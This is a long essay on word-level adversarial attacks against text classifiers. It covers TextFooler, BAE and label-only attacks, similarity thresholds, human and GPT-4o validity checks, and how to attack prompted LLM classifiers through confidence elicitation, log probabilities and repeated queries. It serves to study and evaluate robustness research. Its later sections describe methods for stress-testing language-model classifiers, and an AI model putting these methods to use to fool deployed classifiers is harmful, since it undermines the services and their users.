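The two encoders' correlations with human ratings on the STS Benchmark don't help convert one encoder's threshold into the other's. Correlation measures how closely scores rise and fall with the ratings, so adding 0.1 to every score or halving them all would leave it unchanged.

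Encoders can also differ in which texts they score as closer. Chiang and Lee found that a small BERT model trained on STS data distinguished antonyms from synonyms better than USE did. Using the same threshold with a different encoder could therefore change both the number and the kinds of mistakes that get through.

The discrepancy doesn't undermine the ratings of TFAdjusted's finished texts, since people read those directly, but it means that anyone who reuses the 0.98 threshold needs to know which encoder it applies to. TextAttack's *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* recommends thresholds derived from human evaluation, but such a threshold holds only for the encoder and other constraints used in the evaluation.

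### Ratings of individual replacements

Hauser and colleagues had people rate single word replacements instead of whole texts. They attacked BERT on AG's News and Yelp with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS. PWWS, an attack from 2019, takes synonyms from WordNet and applies no similarity threshold. For each attack, they collected ten ratings for each of 100 replacements shown as word pairs without context, and five ratings for each of another 100 shown within an 11-word passage. Raters marked how far they agreed that the change preserves the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

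| Attack | Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Average rating in context | Share rated at least "somewhat agree" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.5 | 0.878 | 3.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | none | none | 2.70 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | none | 0.2 | 2.55 | 7% |
| BAE | none | 0.936 | 1.85 | 3% |

BAE had the strictest sentence threshold but the worst ratings. Its language model picks words that fit the context, whether or not they keep the meaning. This result supports Morris and colleagues' finding that a sentence threshold can't replace a word threshold.

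PWWS scored almost as well as TextFooler when people saw only the word pairs, with an average of 3.83 against 3.88. Its average dropped to 2.70 when people saw the words in context. Its synonyms were often related to a sense of the original word that didn't fit the sentence.

From these ratings, Hauser and colleagues estimated how many complete texts preserve the meaning. They call an attack valid only if every replacement in it has an average rating of at least 5. If a share q of replacements is valid, the chance that a text with i replacements is valid is:

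qⁱ

For TextFooler, q is 0.24, so the chance that a text is valid is 24% with one replacement, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Hauser and colleagues weight these chances by how many words the attacks changed, and estimate that about 4% of TextFooler's successful texts and about 1% of BAE's are valid. Their claim that 96% to 99% of the attacks don't preserve meaning comes from these estimates.

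The formula treats the replacements in a text as independent, which Hauser and colleagues acknowledge is false. They argue that their estimate is still generous, because people are less likely to accept a text as more of its words change. But good replacements may also cluster, since some texts contain many words with close synonyms and others contain almost none. If every TextFooler text had the same number of replacements, and the replacements within each text were either all valid or all invalid, 24% of the texts would be valid instead of 4%. The estimate also depends on the strict rule that a single poor replacement disqualifies the text.

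The 96% to 99% range is a rough calculation from 400 replacements that people rated in context, without rating the complete texts. Morris and colleagues did have people rate complete texts, and those ratings also seem unfavourable to TextFooler, though less so.

### Higher thresholds favour changes of word form

To find out why the ratings were poor, Chiang and Lee checked the replacements against WordNet, which lists synonyms separately for each sense of a word. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" is a synonym for "recommend" in the sense used, while "urge" is a synonym only in another sense.

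PWWS replaced 26,600 words on AG's News. Only 20.2% of the replacements had the right sense (16.2% in an appendix to the paper), and 75.4% had a wrong one. TextFooler takes its replacements from counter-fitted word vectors, which did worse on this test. Of a word's 30 nearest neighbours in those vectors, an average of 1.2 were synonyms in any sense and 27.2 had no listed relation to the word.

Chiang and Lee then tested whether a word threshold could separate synonyms of the right sense from other words. They used a score where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

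| Right-sense synonyms compared with | Score |
|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.980 |
| Random rare words | 0.919 |
| Random common words | 0.900 |
| Synonyms of another sense | 0.627 |
| Other forms of the same word | 0.433 |

A threshold on word similarity removes most antonyms and unrelated words, but it is poor at removing synonyms for the wrong sense of a word. The last score is below 0.5 because "vote" and "voted" tend to be closer together than "vote" and a true synonym. Raising the threshold therefore removes true synonyms before it removes changes of word form.

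USE also failed to separate valid from invalid replacements. Replacing words with antonyms lowered its similarity scores about as much as replacing them with synonyms. Even when Chiang and Lee substituted random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above. Two newer, stronger encoders from the Sentence-BERT family failed as well.

TFAdjusted's texts fit this pattern. In one news item it changed "Recall Vote" to "Recall Voted" and "world oil market" to "world oil marketed". Morris and colleagues' first example changes "Skip the film" to "Skip the films". Readers can still tell what such texts mean, so they may rate them highly for meaning despite the faulty grammar.

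TFAdjusted's grammar check was supposed to prevent new grammatical errors, and Morris and colleagues report that none of its texts contained any. However, they counted errors with LanguageTool, the same checker that the attack had to satisfy. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which LanguageTool had found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then detected an average of 0.97 errors per item. The true number of new errors in TFAdjusted's texts is therefore probably well above zero.

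Human readers accept many more word replacements than WordNet lists as synonyms. Chiang and Lee found that fewer than 1% of TextFooler's replacements against BERT on AG's News were synonyms of the right sense, and another 8% or so were synonyms of other senses or forms of the same word. Yet the workers in Hauser and colleagues' study accepted 24% of TextFooler's replacements in context. The samples differ, but a word can be an acceptable substitute without being listed as a synonym in WordNet.

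### When people write the attacks

If TextFooler's texts are poor because its thresholds are crude, people who understand the text might do better. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) recruited 43 people to attack RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on IMDB reviews. Participants could replace single words but not add or delete any. They saw the words that most influenced the classifier in colour, and its updated prediction after every change.

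Participants switched the classifier's label for 86% of the reviews when they could ignore meaning and grammar, and for 49% when they had to preserve both. Other people then rated the sentiment of the finished reviews, and only 58% of those that switched the label still had their original sentiment. With instructions to preserve the meaning, participants therefore changed the label and kept the sentiment in roughly 28% of attempts.

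By the same test, 93% of TextFooler's successful texts kept their sentiment, close to the 92% label agreement that Jin and colleagues found. But a review can keep its sentiment when a sentence in it changes its meaning. In one review, TextFooler changed "one of the dullest movies" to "one of the neatest movies", which hardly anyone would say preserves the meaning. Raters who saw the full review still gave it the most negative score possible, presumably because the rest of it was so hostile.

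Mozes and colleagues also compared how natural the texts that had kept their sentiment seemed. They found no significant difference between the successful human texts and those from any of the four automatic attacks. They suggest that allowing only single-word replacements may be unrealistic even for people, and that attacks on whole phrases might produce better texts.

An adversarial text can also preserve the original's meaning and still look altered. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi et al., 2023) surveyed 378 people about more than 3,000 original and adversarial texts, covering nine attacks and three datasets. Participants recognised 60.3% of the adversarial texts as computer-altered and could often identify the exact word that had been changed.

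Morris and colleagues had found a similar rate for TextFooler on MR, where judges flagged 57% of the altered reviews. The judges also flagged 18.6% of the originals, so some of their correct answers were probably lucky guesses. Their overall accuracy was 69.2% for TextFooler and 58.8% for TFAdjusted, compared with 50% for chance. The stricter thresholds therefore made the changes harder to spot, as well as better at preserving meaning.

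### Could strict thresholds exclude valid attacks?

Hauser and colleagues agree that TextFooler's thresholds are too loose, but argue that 0.9 and 0.98 are too strict. In their data, people were more likely to accept replacements with higher word and sentence similarity, but they also accepted some that scored well below these limits.

Suppose an attack could make 100 different replacements in a text and people would accept 40 of them. A strict threshold might leave 10 replacements, 9 of them acceptable. The share of acceptable replacements would rise from 40% to 90%, but the threshold would also reject 31 acceptable ones. If one of those 31 changes the classifier's label, the classifier has a real weakness that the strict threshold hides.

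TFAdjusted's 10.6% success rate on MR could therefore understate how often a valid attack exists. The rate could also be an overestimate, since some of the texts that pass the thresholds have faulty grammar or a changed meaning. Morris and colleagues claim only that models are relatively robust to current synonym attacks under these conditions, and they leave open how robust BERT would be to careful paraphrases.

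Hauser and colleagues tried several thresholds between the two extremes, comparing each new version with the original text.

| Word threshold | Sentence threshold | Success on AG's News | Success on Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.878 | 25.0% | 49.2% |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 22.5% | 42.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.90 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 7.5% | 11.1% |

Fairly small changes in the thresholds can halve the success rate, and no human study here shows which row has the correct thresholds. Hauser and colleagues didn't have people rate the complete texts from these runs, so it is unknown how many of the successful attacks in each row preserve the meaning.

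Researchers could have people rate the finished texts and count only those that pass. Morris and colleagues paid $0.06 per rating, so ten ratings for each of 100 texts would cost $60 before any fees. The attack's search would still need an automatic threshold, because it may test hundreds of candidates for a single text.

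## Can a text pass the threshold and still deserve a different label?

The formula that Jin and colleagues use relies on the unstated premise that a changed text keeps its correct label if its similarity to the original is at least ε.

The premise rests on two assumptions: that a high similarity score means the texts have the same meaning, and that texts with the same meaning deserve the same label. The second assumption can fail, as in the "why" to "wherefore" example from Morris and colleagues.

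### When score, meaning and label come apart

Meaning and label can change together or separately.

| Change | Task | Same meaning? | Same correct label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "weak" to "feeble" | sentiment of a film review | yes | yes |
| "poor script" to "short script" | sentiment of a film review | no | yes |
| "why" to "wherefore" | modern or Early Modern English | yes | no |
| "kid" to "girl" | does one sentence follow from another? | no | no |

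The "kid" example comes from Jin and colleagues' analysis of TextFooler's errors. The sentence "a kid with red hat is running" entails that a kid is running, but not that a girl is running, because the kid may be a boy. Replacing "kid" with "girl" therefore changes the correct label from "entailment" to "neutral". A classifier that makes the same change is right both times, but the formula counts it as a successful attack. In a film review, the same replacement would hardly ever affect the label.

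The "short script" example is from *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021). The meaning has changed, because a short script isn't necessarily a bad one. But the review still calls the story boring, so the classifier was wrong to switch its label from negative to positive.

Changing a single word can also reverse a text's correct label, as in Ebrahimi and colleagues' example of replacing "good" with "bad" in "this was a good movie". Counter-fitted word vectors protect fairly reliably against direct antonyms. Chiang and Lee found none among the 30 nearest neighbours of the words that TextFooler had replaced, while BERT's top 30 suggestions contained an average of 0.06 to 0.09 antonyms per word.

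Replacements that aren't antonyms can also change a review's sentiment. In one review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. Morris and colleagues list this as a failure to preserve meaning. BERT's new label is also arguably correct, since "baffling" and "sappy" are both complaints.

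The premise can also fail in the other direction, when a text keeps its label but scores below the threshold. TextFooler's SNLI texts against BERT had an average USE similarity of 0.45, yet people gave the same label to both versions in 85% of a sample. If the scores are cosine similarities and none is negative, at least 44% of the texts scored below 0.80. Even if these included every text whose label changed, about 29% of the texts would keep their label but fail a threshold of 0.80. This is a rough illustration because the scale of the published scores is uncertain.

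Jin and colleagues' definition also misses cases where a model keeps its label even though the correct one has changed. *Balanced Adversarial Training* (2022) calls such models "obstinate" and calls models that change their label when they shouldn't "fickle". The definition covers only fickleness. A useless classifier that labels every review negative would therefore have an attack success rate of 0%, since no rewording can change its label.

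### Second-order adversarial examples

An attack with a similarity threshold involves two models, the target model F and the similarity model S, and either can be wrong. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (Morris, 2020) separates the two errors. In a first-order adversarial example, S correctly gives a high score to a text whose meaning is unchanged, but F mislabels it. In a second-order adversarial example, S gives a high score to a text whose meaning has changed, regardless of F's output.

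Morris illustrates this with an entailment model, which decides whether one sentence follows from another. The first sentence describes two bearded men sitting side by side. An attack changes the second from "Two men are sitting down" to "Two women are standing down". The model correctly changes its answer from "entailment" to "contradiction", but USE's similarity score does not reflect the change in meaning. A standard attack would report this as a flaw in the entailment model.

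The similarity model and the classifier can also both be wrong about the same text. If the similarity model accepts "short script" as equivalent to "poor script" and the classifier then labels the boring film's review positive, both have made a mistake. So even when an attack has fooled the similarity model, someone still has to check whether the classifier's label is correct.

The attack's search makes second-order examples more common among its successes than among the texts it tries. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 candidates pass the similarity check and the correct label has changed in 20 of them. A good classifier correctly switches its label on 19 of those 20 and wrongly switches it on 10 of the other 980. The attack then has 29 "successes" to choose from, and in 66% of them the classifier is right. With a worse classifier that wrongly switches on 100 of the 980, the share is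 only 16%. In general, the fewer mistakes a classifier makes, the more an attack's success rate depends on mistakes by the similarity model.

### Testing the similarity model

USE and BERTScore use different scales, so comparing them at the same ε would be unfair. Morris instead proposes a constraint robustness curve. For each ε, it plots the success rate of an attack on the classifier against the success rate of an attack on the similarity model itself. Lowering ε raises both rates, but with a good similarity model, the attack on the classifier starts to succeed well before the attack on the similarity model does.

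The summary score is the Adjusted Constraint C-Statistic (ACCS):

ACCS = area under the curve / (highest first-order rate × highest second-order rate)

In Morris's example, the highest rates are 0.7 and 0.3 and the area is 0.105, so the ACCS is 0.105 / (0.7 × 0.3) = 0.5. Higher scores are better, and a check that lets through all the second-order examples at a single threshold scores 0.

Morris attacks the classifier by replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, and the similarity model by replacing them with antonyms. The attack on the similarity model succeeds if it changes at least three words while the similarity stays at or above ε. A language model rejects replacements that are too improbable in their context. Morris ran the attacks on 100 texts from each of three datasets and compared full texts instead of using TextFooler's 15-word window. SST-2 is another collection of film reviews,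 and ALBERT is a smaller relative of BERT.

| Dataset | Target model | ACCS of BERTScore | ACCS of USE |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | BERT | 0.590 | 0.730 |
| SNLI | ALBERT | 0.569 | 0.678 |
| SNLI | DistilBERT | 0.575 | 0.721 |
| SST-2 | BERT | 0.290 | 0.423 |
| SST-2 | ALBERT | 0.407 | 0.464 |
| SST-2 | DistilBERT | 0.405 | 0.511 |
| MR | BERT | 0.382 | 0.383 |
| MR | ALBERT | 0.388 | 0.427 |
| MR | DistilBERT | 0.448 | 0.466 |

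USE scored higher in all nine cases, although BERTScore had done better in earlier tests on deliberately misleading paraphrases. Morris calls USE effective and BERTScore "nearly ineffectual". That is too strong for MR, where the two were almost tied when BERT was the target. Morris also acknowledges that neither score is especially high.

The attacks found first-order examples more than twice as often as second-order ones at any point on the curves. Morris infers that most adversarial texts in the literature may be first-order. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the two attacks are not equally hard. Many words have no antonym, so a short sentence may not contain three words that can be replaced with one, whereas the attack on the classifier can succeed with a single synonym.

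The experiment also relies on WordNet synonyms preserving the meaning of the text. When Chiang and Lee checked the WordNet synonyms that PWWS uses, most had the wrong sense, so some of Morris's "first-order" examples are probably second-order.

Checking for antonyms is an imperfect way to tell whether the correct label has changed. In one of Morris's examples, the attack changes "please" to "displease", "love" to "hate" and "young" to "old". The altered review says that the film may displease people who hate films full of pop songs. The first two changes partly cancel out, and the review is as negative as before.

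### What GPT-4o and human readers made of the labels

To check the labels directly, Guo and colleagues asked GPT-4o to classify the texts that five label-only attacks had produced against BERT with the smallest query budget. The table shows how often GPT-4o chose the original text's correct label.

| Dataset | Original texts | HLA | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack | LBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
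| MR | 91.5% | 60.6% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| AG's News | 89.4% | 79.0% | 82.1% | 75.5% | 73.2% | 87.4% |
| Yelp | 98.4% | 92.6% | 93.0% | 92.0% | 92.6% | 94.7% |
| IMDB | 93.3% | 61.0% | 88.8% | 88.9% | 89.3% | 91.9% |

On MR, GPT-4o gave the opposite label to more than a third of the texts from most of the attacks, where random guessing would do so for half. LBA had the best result on every dataset, and Guo and colleagues take this as evidence that it preserves meaning best. But it beat TextHoaxer by only 0.1 percentage points on MR, even though its texts had a higher average USE similarity (0.85 versus 0.79).

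The similarity a text needs to keep its original label can vary widely between datasets. HLA's Yelp texts had an average similarity of only 0.69, yet GPT-4o gave 92.6% of them the original label. LBA's MR texts averaged 0.85, but GPT-4o gave only 66.2% of them the original label. A long review usually repeats its opinion, so its label can stay the same after many bad replacements, while the label of a one-sentence review may depend on a single word. A threshold strict enough for MR would probably reject many valid attacks on Yelp.

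Text length doesn't fully explain how often adversarial texts keep their original label. On IMDB, the average similarity was 0.82 for HLA's texts and 0.84 for LeapAttack's, but GPT-4o gave the original label to 61.0% of HLA's texts and 88.9% of LeapAttack's. Guo and colleagues don't explain this gap.

They also asked ten volunteers to label the adversarial versions of 50 texts from MR and 50 from IMDB, this time made with the middle query budget.

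| Attack | Correct labels on MR | Correct labels on IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| LBA | 70.4% | 90.6% |
| LeapAttack | 67.5% | 86.9% |
| TextHoaxer | 66.0% | 88.6% |
| HQA-Attack | 65.2% | 88.3% |
| HLA | 62.8% | 64.4% |

These results are close to GPT-4o's, including the odd result for HLA on IMDB, so GPT-4o's mistakes probably don't explain the low figures on MR. However, Guo and colleagues don't report how well the volunteers labelled the original texts. Some MR reviews are hard to classify even before an attack, and the volunteers might have mislabelled some of those.

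A text can also keep its label but be hard to read. GPT-4o rated only 15.5% of LBA's texts on AG's News as fully understandable, although it gave 87.4% of them the original label. A few surviving words such as "football" can be enough to identify a sports article.

### How much does the success rate shrink?

If only label-preserving texts count as successes, the success rate becomes:

label-preserving success rate = success rate × share of successful texts that keep their label

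The table applies this to BERT, using GPT-4o's labels. All five attacks had the same success rate on each dataset.

| Dataset | Published success rate | LBA, label-preserving only | HLA, label-preserving only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 90.7% | 60.0% | 54.9% |
| AG's News | 78.0% | 68.2% | 61.6% |
| Yelp | 97.1% | 92.0% | 90.0% |
| IMDB | 87.3% | 80.2% | 53.3% |

LBA's success rate on MR falls by about 31 percentage points, but BERT still looks far from robust. The drop is similar with the human labels, from 93.6% to 65.9% at the middle budget.

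These figures assume that GPT-4o is always right, which it isn't. Suppose it mislabels 8.5% of the adversarial MR texts, as it did with the originals, whichever label is correct. If k is the share of texts that keep their label, then:

0.915k + 0.085(1 − k) = 0.662, so k ≈ 0.695

LBA's success rate would then be 63.0% instead of 60.0%. GPT-4o may well make more mistakes on strangely worded texts. If its error rate were 20%, k would be 0.77 and the success rate would be 69.8%.

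The calculation also counts every rejected text as a failed attack. An attack that checked labels during its search could have tried another wording, so the result applies to the texts Guo and colleagues collected and may understate how vulnerable BERT is.

The reduction is smaller for TextFooler. Its success rate against BERT on SNLI was 95.5%, and people gave the original and altered versions the same label for 85% of the sampled texts, which lowers the success rate to 81%. On MR, the agreement was 92% for texts aimed at WordLSTM, which lowers the success rate from 96% to 88%. TextFooler has similarity thresholds and the label-only attacks in Guo and colleagues' test had none, so the thresholds may have kept some labels from changing. However, the studies used different target models and judges, and Jin and colleagues compared people's labels for the two versions instead of checking them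 against the correct label.

### Entailment models and task-specific rules

An entailment model could replace the similarity score. If each of two texts follows from the other, they should have the same meaning. Both directions need checking because "a girl is running" implies "a kid is running". A check in that direction alone would accept the change from "kid" to "girl", which the reverse check would reject.

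In Morris's example of the men and women, an entailment model detected a change that USE missed, but one example doesn't establish how reliable the method is. TextFooler's results on SNLI show that entailment models are also easy to attack. An attack that searches for texts that pass its entailment check will probably find some that the check should have rejected.

Requiring entailment in both directions can also be too strict. "The film is dull and long" doesn't follow from "The film is dull", but both are negative. No test of meaning can catch "wherefore", because the meaning hasn't changed.

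A rule made for one task can address such cases. An attack on a classifier that estimates when an English text was written could leave archaic words alone, and an attack on an entailment model could avoid replacing a word with a more specific one. For sentiment, a rule that protects words such as "great" and "awful" would leave most replacements unchecked. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) found that only 16% to 23% of the words replaced by various attacks had a sentiment value in a standard word list. The rule would also miss a change from "hardly memorable" to "highly memorable" if the list doesn't include "hardly".

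### Can a language model judge the texts?

A language model can compare whole texts and take the task into account. The most relevant test is in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), where a model judged whether adversarial texts meant the same as the originals, and two people judged 150 of the same examples. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was 0.680 and 0.639 between the model and each person, and 0.634 between the two people.

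By this measure, the judge was about as good as another person. But the people often disagreed about what counts as equivalent, so a high score against one person wouldn't establish whether a text is valid.

The number of answers a question allows can affect how often a language model agrees with people. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a language model to sort chatbot conversations into categories, which is a different task. Where two people agreed on the answer, the model matched them in 84% to 96% of cases for most questions, but in only 44.9% for a question with four possible answers. Merging those four answers into two raised the figure to 85.2%. Asking "Is this review still negative?" is therefore probably safer than asking for a similarity grade on a fine scale.

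Asking a judge several times may help find doubtful cases. *Edit Recommendation* (2026) used three votes to decide whether two requests for changes to a text would lead to the same edit. The majority agreed with a person on 93 of 100 pairs. Agreement was 95% when the votes were unanimous and 50% when they were split two to one, but only four pairs had split votes, so the 50% is very uncertain.

Good agreement on ordinary texts doesn't guarantee the same on texts from an attack. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) describes a minimal change to a text that raised a judge's score from 9.3 to 10.0. If an attack uses a language model as its similarity check and searches for texts that pass, it may produce second-order examples against that model, just as it can with USE.

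A judge that resembles the target model can also make the same mistakes, depending on what it is asked. If an attack has fooled GPT-4o into labelling a negative review positive, and GPT-4o is then asked the same question as the judge, it will probably label the review positive again. The attack would then look invalid, as if it had changed the review's true label. With the same model, the same prompt and no randomness, every successful text would fail the label check.

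If the judge instead compares the meaning of the two texts, it may miss a change and accept an invalid attack. This comparison can therefore overstate the success rate, whereas a label check by a similar model tends to understate it.

Guo and colleagues avoided the worst case by giving GPT-4o texts written to fool BERT. But in a separate experiment, LBA fooled a smaller model from the GPT-4o family on about 72% of the MR reviews, so some of the wordings that fooled BERT may also fool GPT-4o. Guo and colleagues' human labels are an important check on this. The hallucination study used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both as the judge and as one of the targets. The judge's agreement with people was similar on its own answers and on another model's, but the study reports this comparison only for judgements about hallucinations, not about meaning.

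### How many texts should people label?

People can label a random sample of the successful texts, which avoids relying on another model. The main limit is the size of the sample. If a share p of n sampled texts keeps its label, the margin of error at the usual 95% level is about:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p at 70%, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points for 50 texts, 6 for 200 and 4.5 for 400. Guo and colleagues used 50 texts per dataset, so LBA's 70.4% on MR could easily be a few points too high or too low, and its three-point lead over LeapAttack is weak evidence of a real difference. Having ten people label each text reduces the effect of careless readers, but it doesn't make the 50 texts more representative.

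The sample should include the original texts, unmarked and in random order, so that researchers can measure how often people mislabel an unchanged text. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) proposes a statistical test of whether a language model can replace the human labellers. If a model passes the test on a sample of texts from the attack, it could label the remaining texts, and people could decide the cases where its votes are split.

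Chiang and Lee also recommend testing grammar checkers and sentence encoders on abnormal sentences before using them in an attack. Researchers could test an entailment model or a language-model judge in the same way. They could give it pairs such as "kid" and "girl", where they already know that the correct label has changed, and count how many it accepts.

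## What do the conditions mean when the classifier is a large language model?

A developer can use a general-purpose language model as a classifier without training it. The developer writes an instruction such as "Label this film review positive or negative, in one word", adds the review and sends both to the model. The model replies with text, and a small program reads the label from the reply. This classifier has three parts besides the text:

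F(X) = r(M(I, X))

I is the instruction, X is the text to classify, M is the language model, and r is the rule that turns the reply into a label. Classification needs this rule because a language model can reply with any text. *OpenAI lancia Decisions API* (2026), an Italian news article, explains that the developer has to ask for a label, interpret the answer and check that it has the expected form.

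Jin and colleagues treat F as a fixed function that gives every text exactly one of the permitted labels. BERT with a classification layer fits that description. Guo and colleagues keep the same notation when they attack Llama 2 and GPT-4o, but it only approximates a prompted model, which may label the same text differently on two runs or reply without a valid label. The classifier also changes whenever the developer edits I or r.

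### The instruction is part of the classifier

Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* compares six classifiers on customers' requests to a bank. Reversing or shuffling the list of possible labels changed four of the 60 answers from a model called Laya, one answer from Claude Opus 5 and none from the other four classifiers. The requests stayed the same, so these labels changed even though the similarity between the original and tested requests was 1. The test was small, and Snowflake, a data company, sells one of the six products, but the result shows that a classifier's answer can depend on input other than the text being classified.

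A success rate therefore applies to a specific combination of model, instruction and rule. "Llama 3 on AG's News" is a different classifier when the instruction changes, so a reader can't compare results from two papers without seeing both instructions.

The rule matters most when the model returns a probability and the developer chooses a cut-off. Suppose a filter gives a spam message a 60% probability of being spam, and a rewording lowers this to 45%. The attack succeeds if the cut-off is 50%, but if it is 70%, the filter had already missed the original message and there was no correct classification to overturn. In *How To Use Decision Models for Evals*, Husain and Saha (2026) say they have noticed people using the default cut-off of 50% without checking whether it suits their task.

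The model can also change during an attack. OpenAI offers developers a model name, "chat-latest", that always points to a recent ChatGPT model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists updates to it on 24 June, 6 August and 7 October. An attack that ran across one of these dates would compare labels from two classifiers.

### Replies without a valid label

A model asked to label a review may answer "mixed" or refuse to answer. If r maps such a reply to "invalid", then F(X_adv) ≠ F(X) is true, and the formula counts the rewording as a successful attack even though the model did not switch to another valid label.

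Suppose a model labels 900 reviews correctly, and an attack gets the wrong label for 180 of them and an invalid reply for another 90. The success rate is 30% if invalid replies count as successes, 20% if they count as failures, and 22% if the researcher drops those 90 reviews. The right choice depends on what the application does with an invalid reply. A spam filter has failed if it lets through every message it can't label, but it may not have failed if it sends those messages to a person.

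Developers can prevent most invalid replies by making the model follow a fixed format, which can include a list of permitted labels. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* announced this feature in August 2024, and the GPT-6 models still support it. With such a list, the model has to pick a label even if none fits, so OpenAI recommends adding an option such as "other", according to *OpenAI lancia Decisions API*. An untargeted attack can then also succeed by changing the correct label to "other", which may be the easiest wrong label to reach.

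### When the same text gets different labels

A language model writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each at random from the more probable ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature near 0, which Formento and colleagues used, the model nearly always picks the most probable token. But OpenAI doesn't let developers set the temperature of GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model.

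Random variation can make an attack look successful. Suppose a model labels "The plot is dull and the acting is weak" negative in 95% of runs, and an attack tries 50 rewordings that leave this percentage unchanged. The chance that at least one of them is labeled positive is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. The attack would then count as a success, although none of the rewordings had an effect.

The natural repair is to replace the label with its probability over repeated runs:

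P(F(X) = y) ≥ a  and  P(F(X_adv) = y) ≤ b  and  Sim(X_adv, X) ≥ ε

Here y is the correct label, and a is larger than b. With a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, the model must label the original correctly in at least 90% of runs and the changed text correctly in at most 50%. If the classifier always gives a text the same label, both probabilities are 0 or 1, and the conditions reduce to the usual F(X) = y and F(X_adv) ≠ y. The gap between a and b excludes texts that the model already labeled unreliably. If both thresholds were 0.5, a fall from 51% to 49% would count as a successful attack.

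To check the second condition, a researcher submits the changed text several more times. If the model still gives the correct label at least half the time, the chance of five wrong labels in five runs is at most 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, so five out of five is enough evidence at the usual 5% level. The table gives the number of wrong labels needed for larger tests, and the chance that a text passes when the model's true error rate on it is 60%, 80% or 95%.

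| Runs | Wrong labels needed | Passes if wrong in 60% of runs | Passes if wrong in 80% | Passes if wrong in 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8% | 33% | 77% |
| 10 | 9 | 5% | 38% | 91% |
| 20 | 15 | 13% | 80% | nearly 100% |
| 100 | 59 | 62% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Five runs are enough to confirm most strong attacks, but they would miss two thirds of the texts that fool the model 80% of the time. Twenty runs are a reasonable compromise.

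The query that first returned the wrong label must not count towards the total, because the attack chose the text based on that result. The test must also be stricter if the attack tests ten candidates for the same review and accepts any that passes. Dividing the 5% among the ten leaves 0.5% for each, which requires eight wrong labels out of eight.

The original text needs checking too, and this takes more runs. To show at the same level that the model labels it correctly at least 90% of the time, a researcher needs 29 correct labels in 29 runs, since 0.9²⁹ is 4.7%. But each text needs this check only once, and the researcher can do it before the attack.

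Attackers can screen out pure noise with far fewer queries. In the example with 50 harmless rewordings, suppose the attack resubmits each apparent success up to twice and drops it as soon as the classifier returns the correct label. The chance of a false success falls from 92% to 0.6%, and the attack needs fewer than three extra queries on average.

### Which interfaces return probabilities in late 2026?

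A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. If the label is a single token, its probability can serve as a confidence score, and an attacker who receives it can run a score-based attack. Providers that return these probabilities usually give them as logarithms, called log probabilities.

According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, requests to its newest models can ask for log probabilities only when "reasoning effort" is set to "none", which makes the model answer without working through the problem first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting. GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra do. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in late October.

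| OpenAI interface | What an attacker can get |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Text only |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Text, and apparently log probabilities when reasoning is off |
| Decisions API, which runs on GPT-6 Luna | A probability, choice or score for each question |

The middle row is an inference from the guide's instructions, and in practice the log probabilities may be missing. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a post on OpenAI's forum about two older models, a developer wanted to use log probabilities as confidence scores for labels, but they came back empty when the developer turned on Structured Outputs. The restriction on reasoning models also predates GPT-6. A user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* traces it to o1-preview, from 2024.

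OpenAI released the Decisions API, a classification product, in beta on 6 October and made it generally available on 22 October. A developer supplies a text, a question and the permitted answers. In an example from *OpenAI lancia Decisions API*, a customer's message about being charged twice gets a probability of 0.95 for the billing department and a separate confidence value of 0.93. TypeSafe's Jev, Perplexity's Decider and Cloudflare's Clef are similar products.

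These products weaken a common argument for label-only attacks. Guo and colleagues write that most real services don't return confidence scores, but by October 2026 several companies were selling classifiers that do. But an attacker benefits only by calling the service directly. A customer who writes to a shop sees only which department replies, not the 0.95. The rules in the table are OpenAI's, and other providers may return more or less. Anyone who runs an open model such as Llama 3 on their own computer can read all its probabilities.

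The Decisions API charges $0.10 per million input tokens and nothing for output. If the instruction and review together take 100 tokens, 1,000 queries cost one cent, a hundredth of the hypothetical price used earlier for TextFooler. An attacker can therefore easily afford to repeat the query for a promising text 20 times.

### Asking the model how confident it is

When a model returns only text, an attacker can still ask it how sure it is. Formento and colleagues call this confidence elicitation, and their attack, CEAttack, uses the answers in place of confidence scores:

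1. A first prompt asks the model for several guesses at the label. The number was 20 for film reviews and news articles, and six for yes-or-no questions.
2. A second prompt asks how confident the model is in each guess, on a five-step scale from "Lowest" to "Highest".
3. The attacker converts the steps to numbers from 1 to 5 and combines them into a score for each label.

The score of label c is its share of the total:

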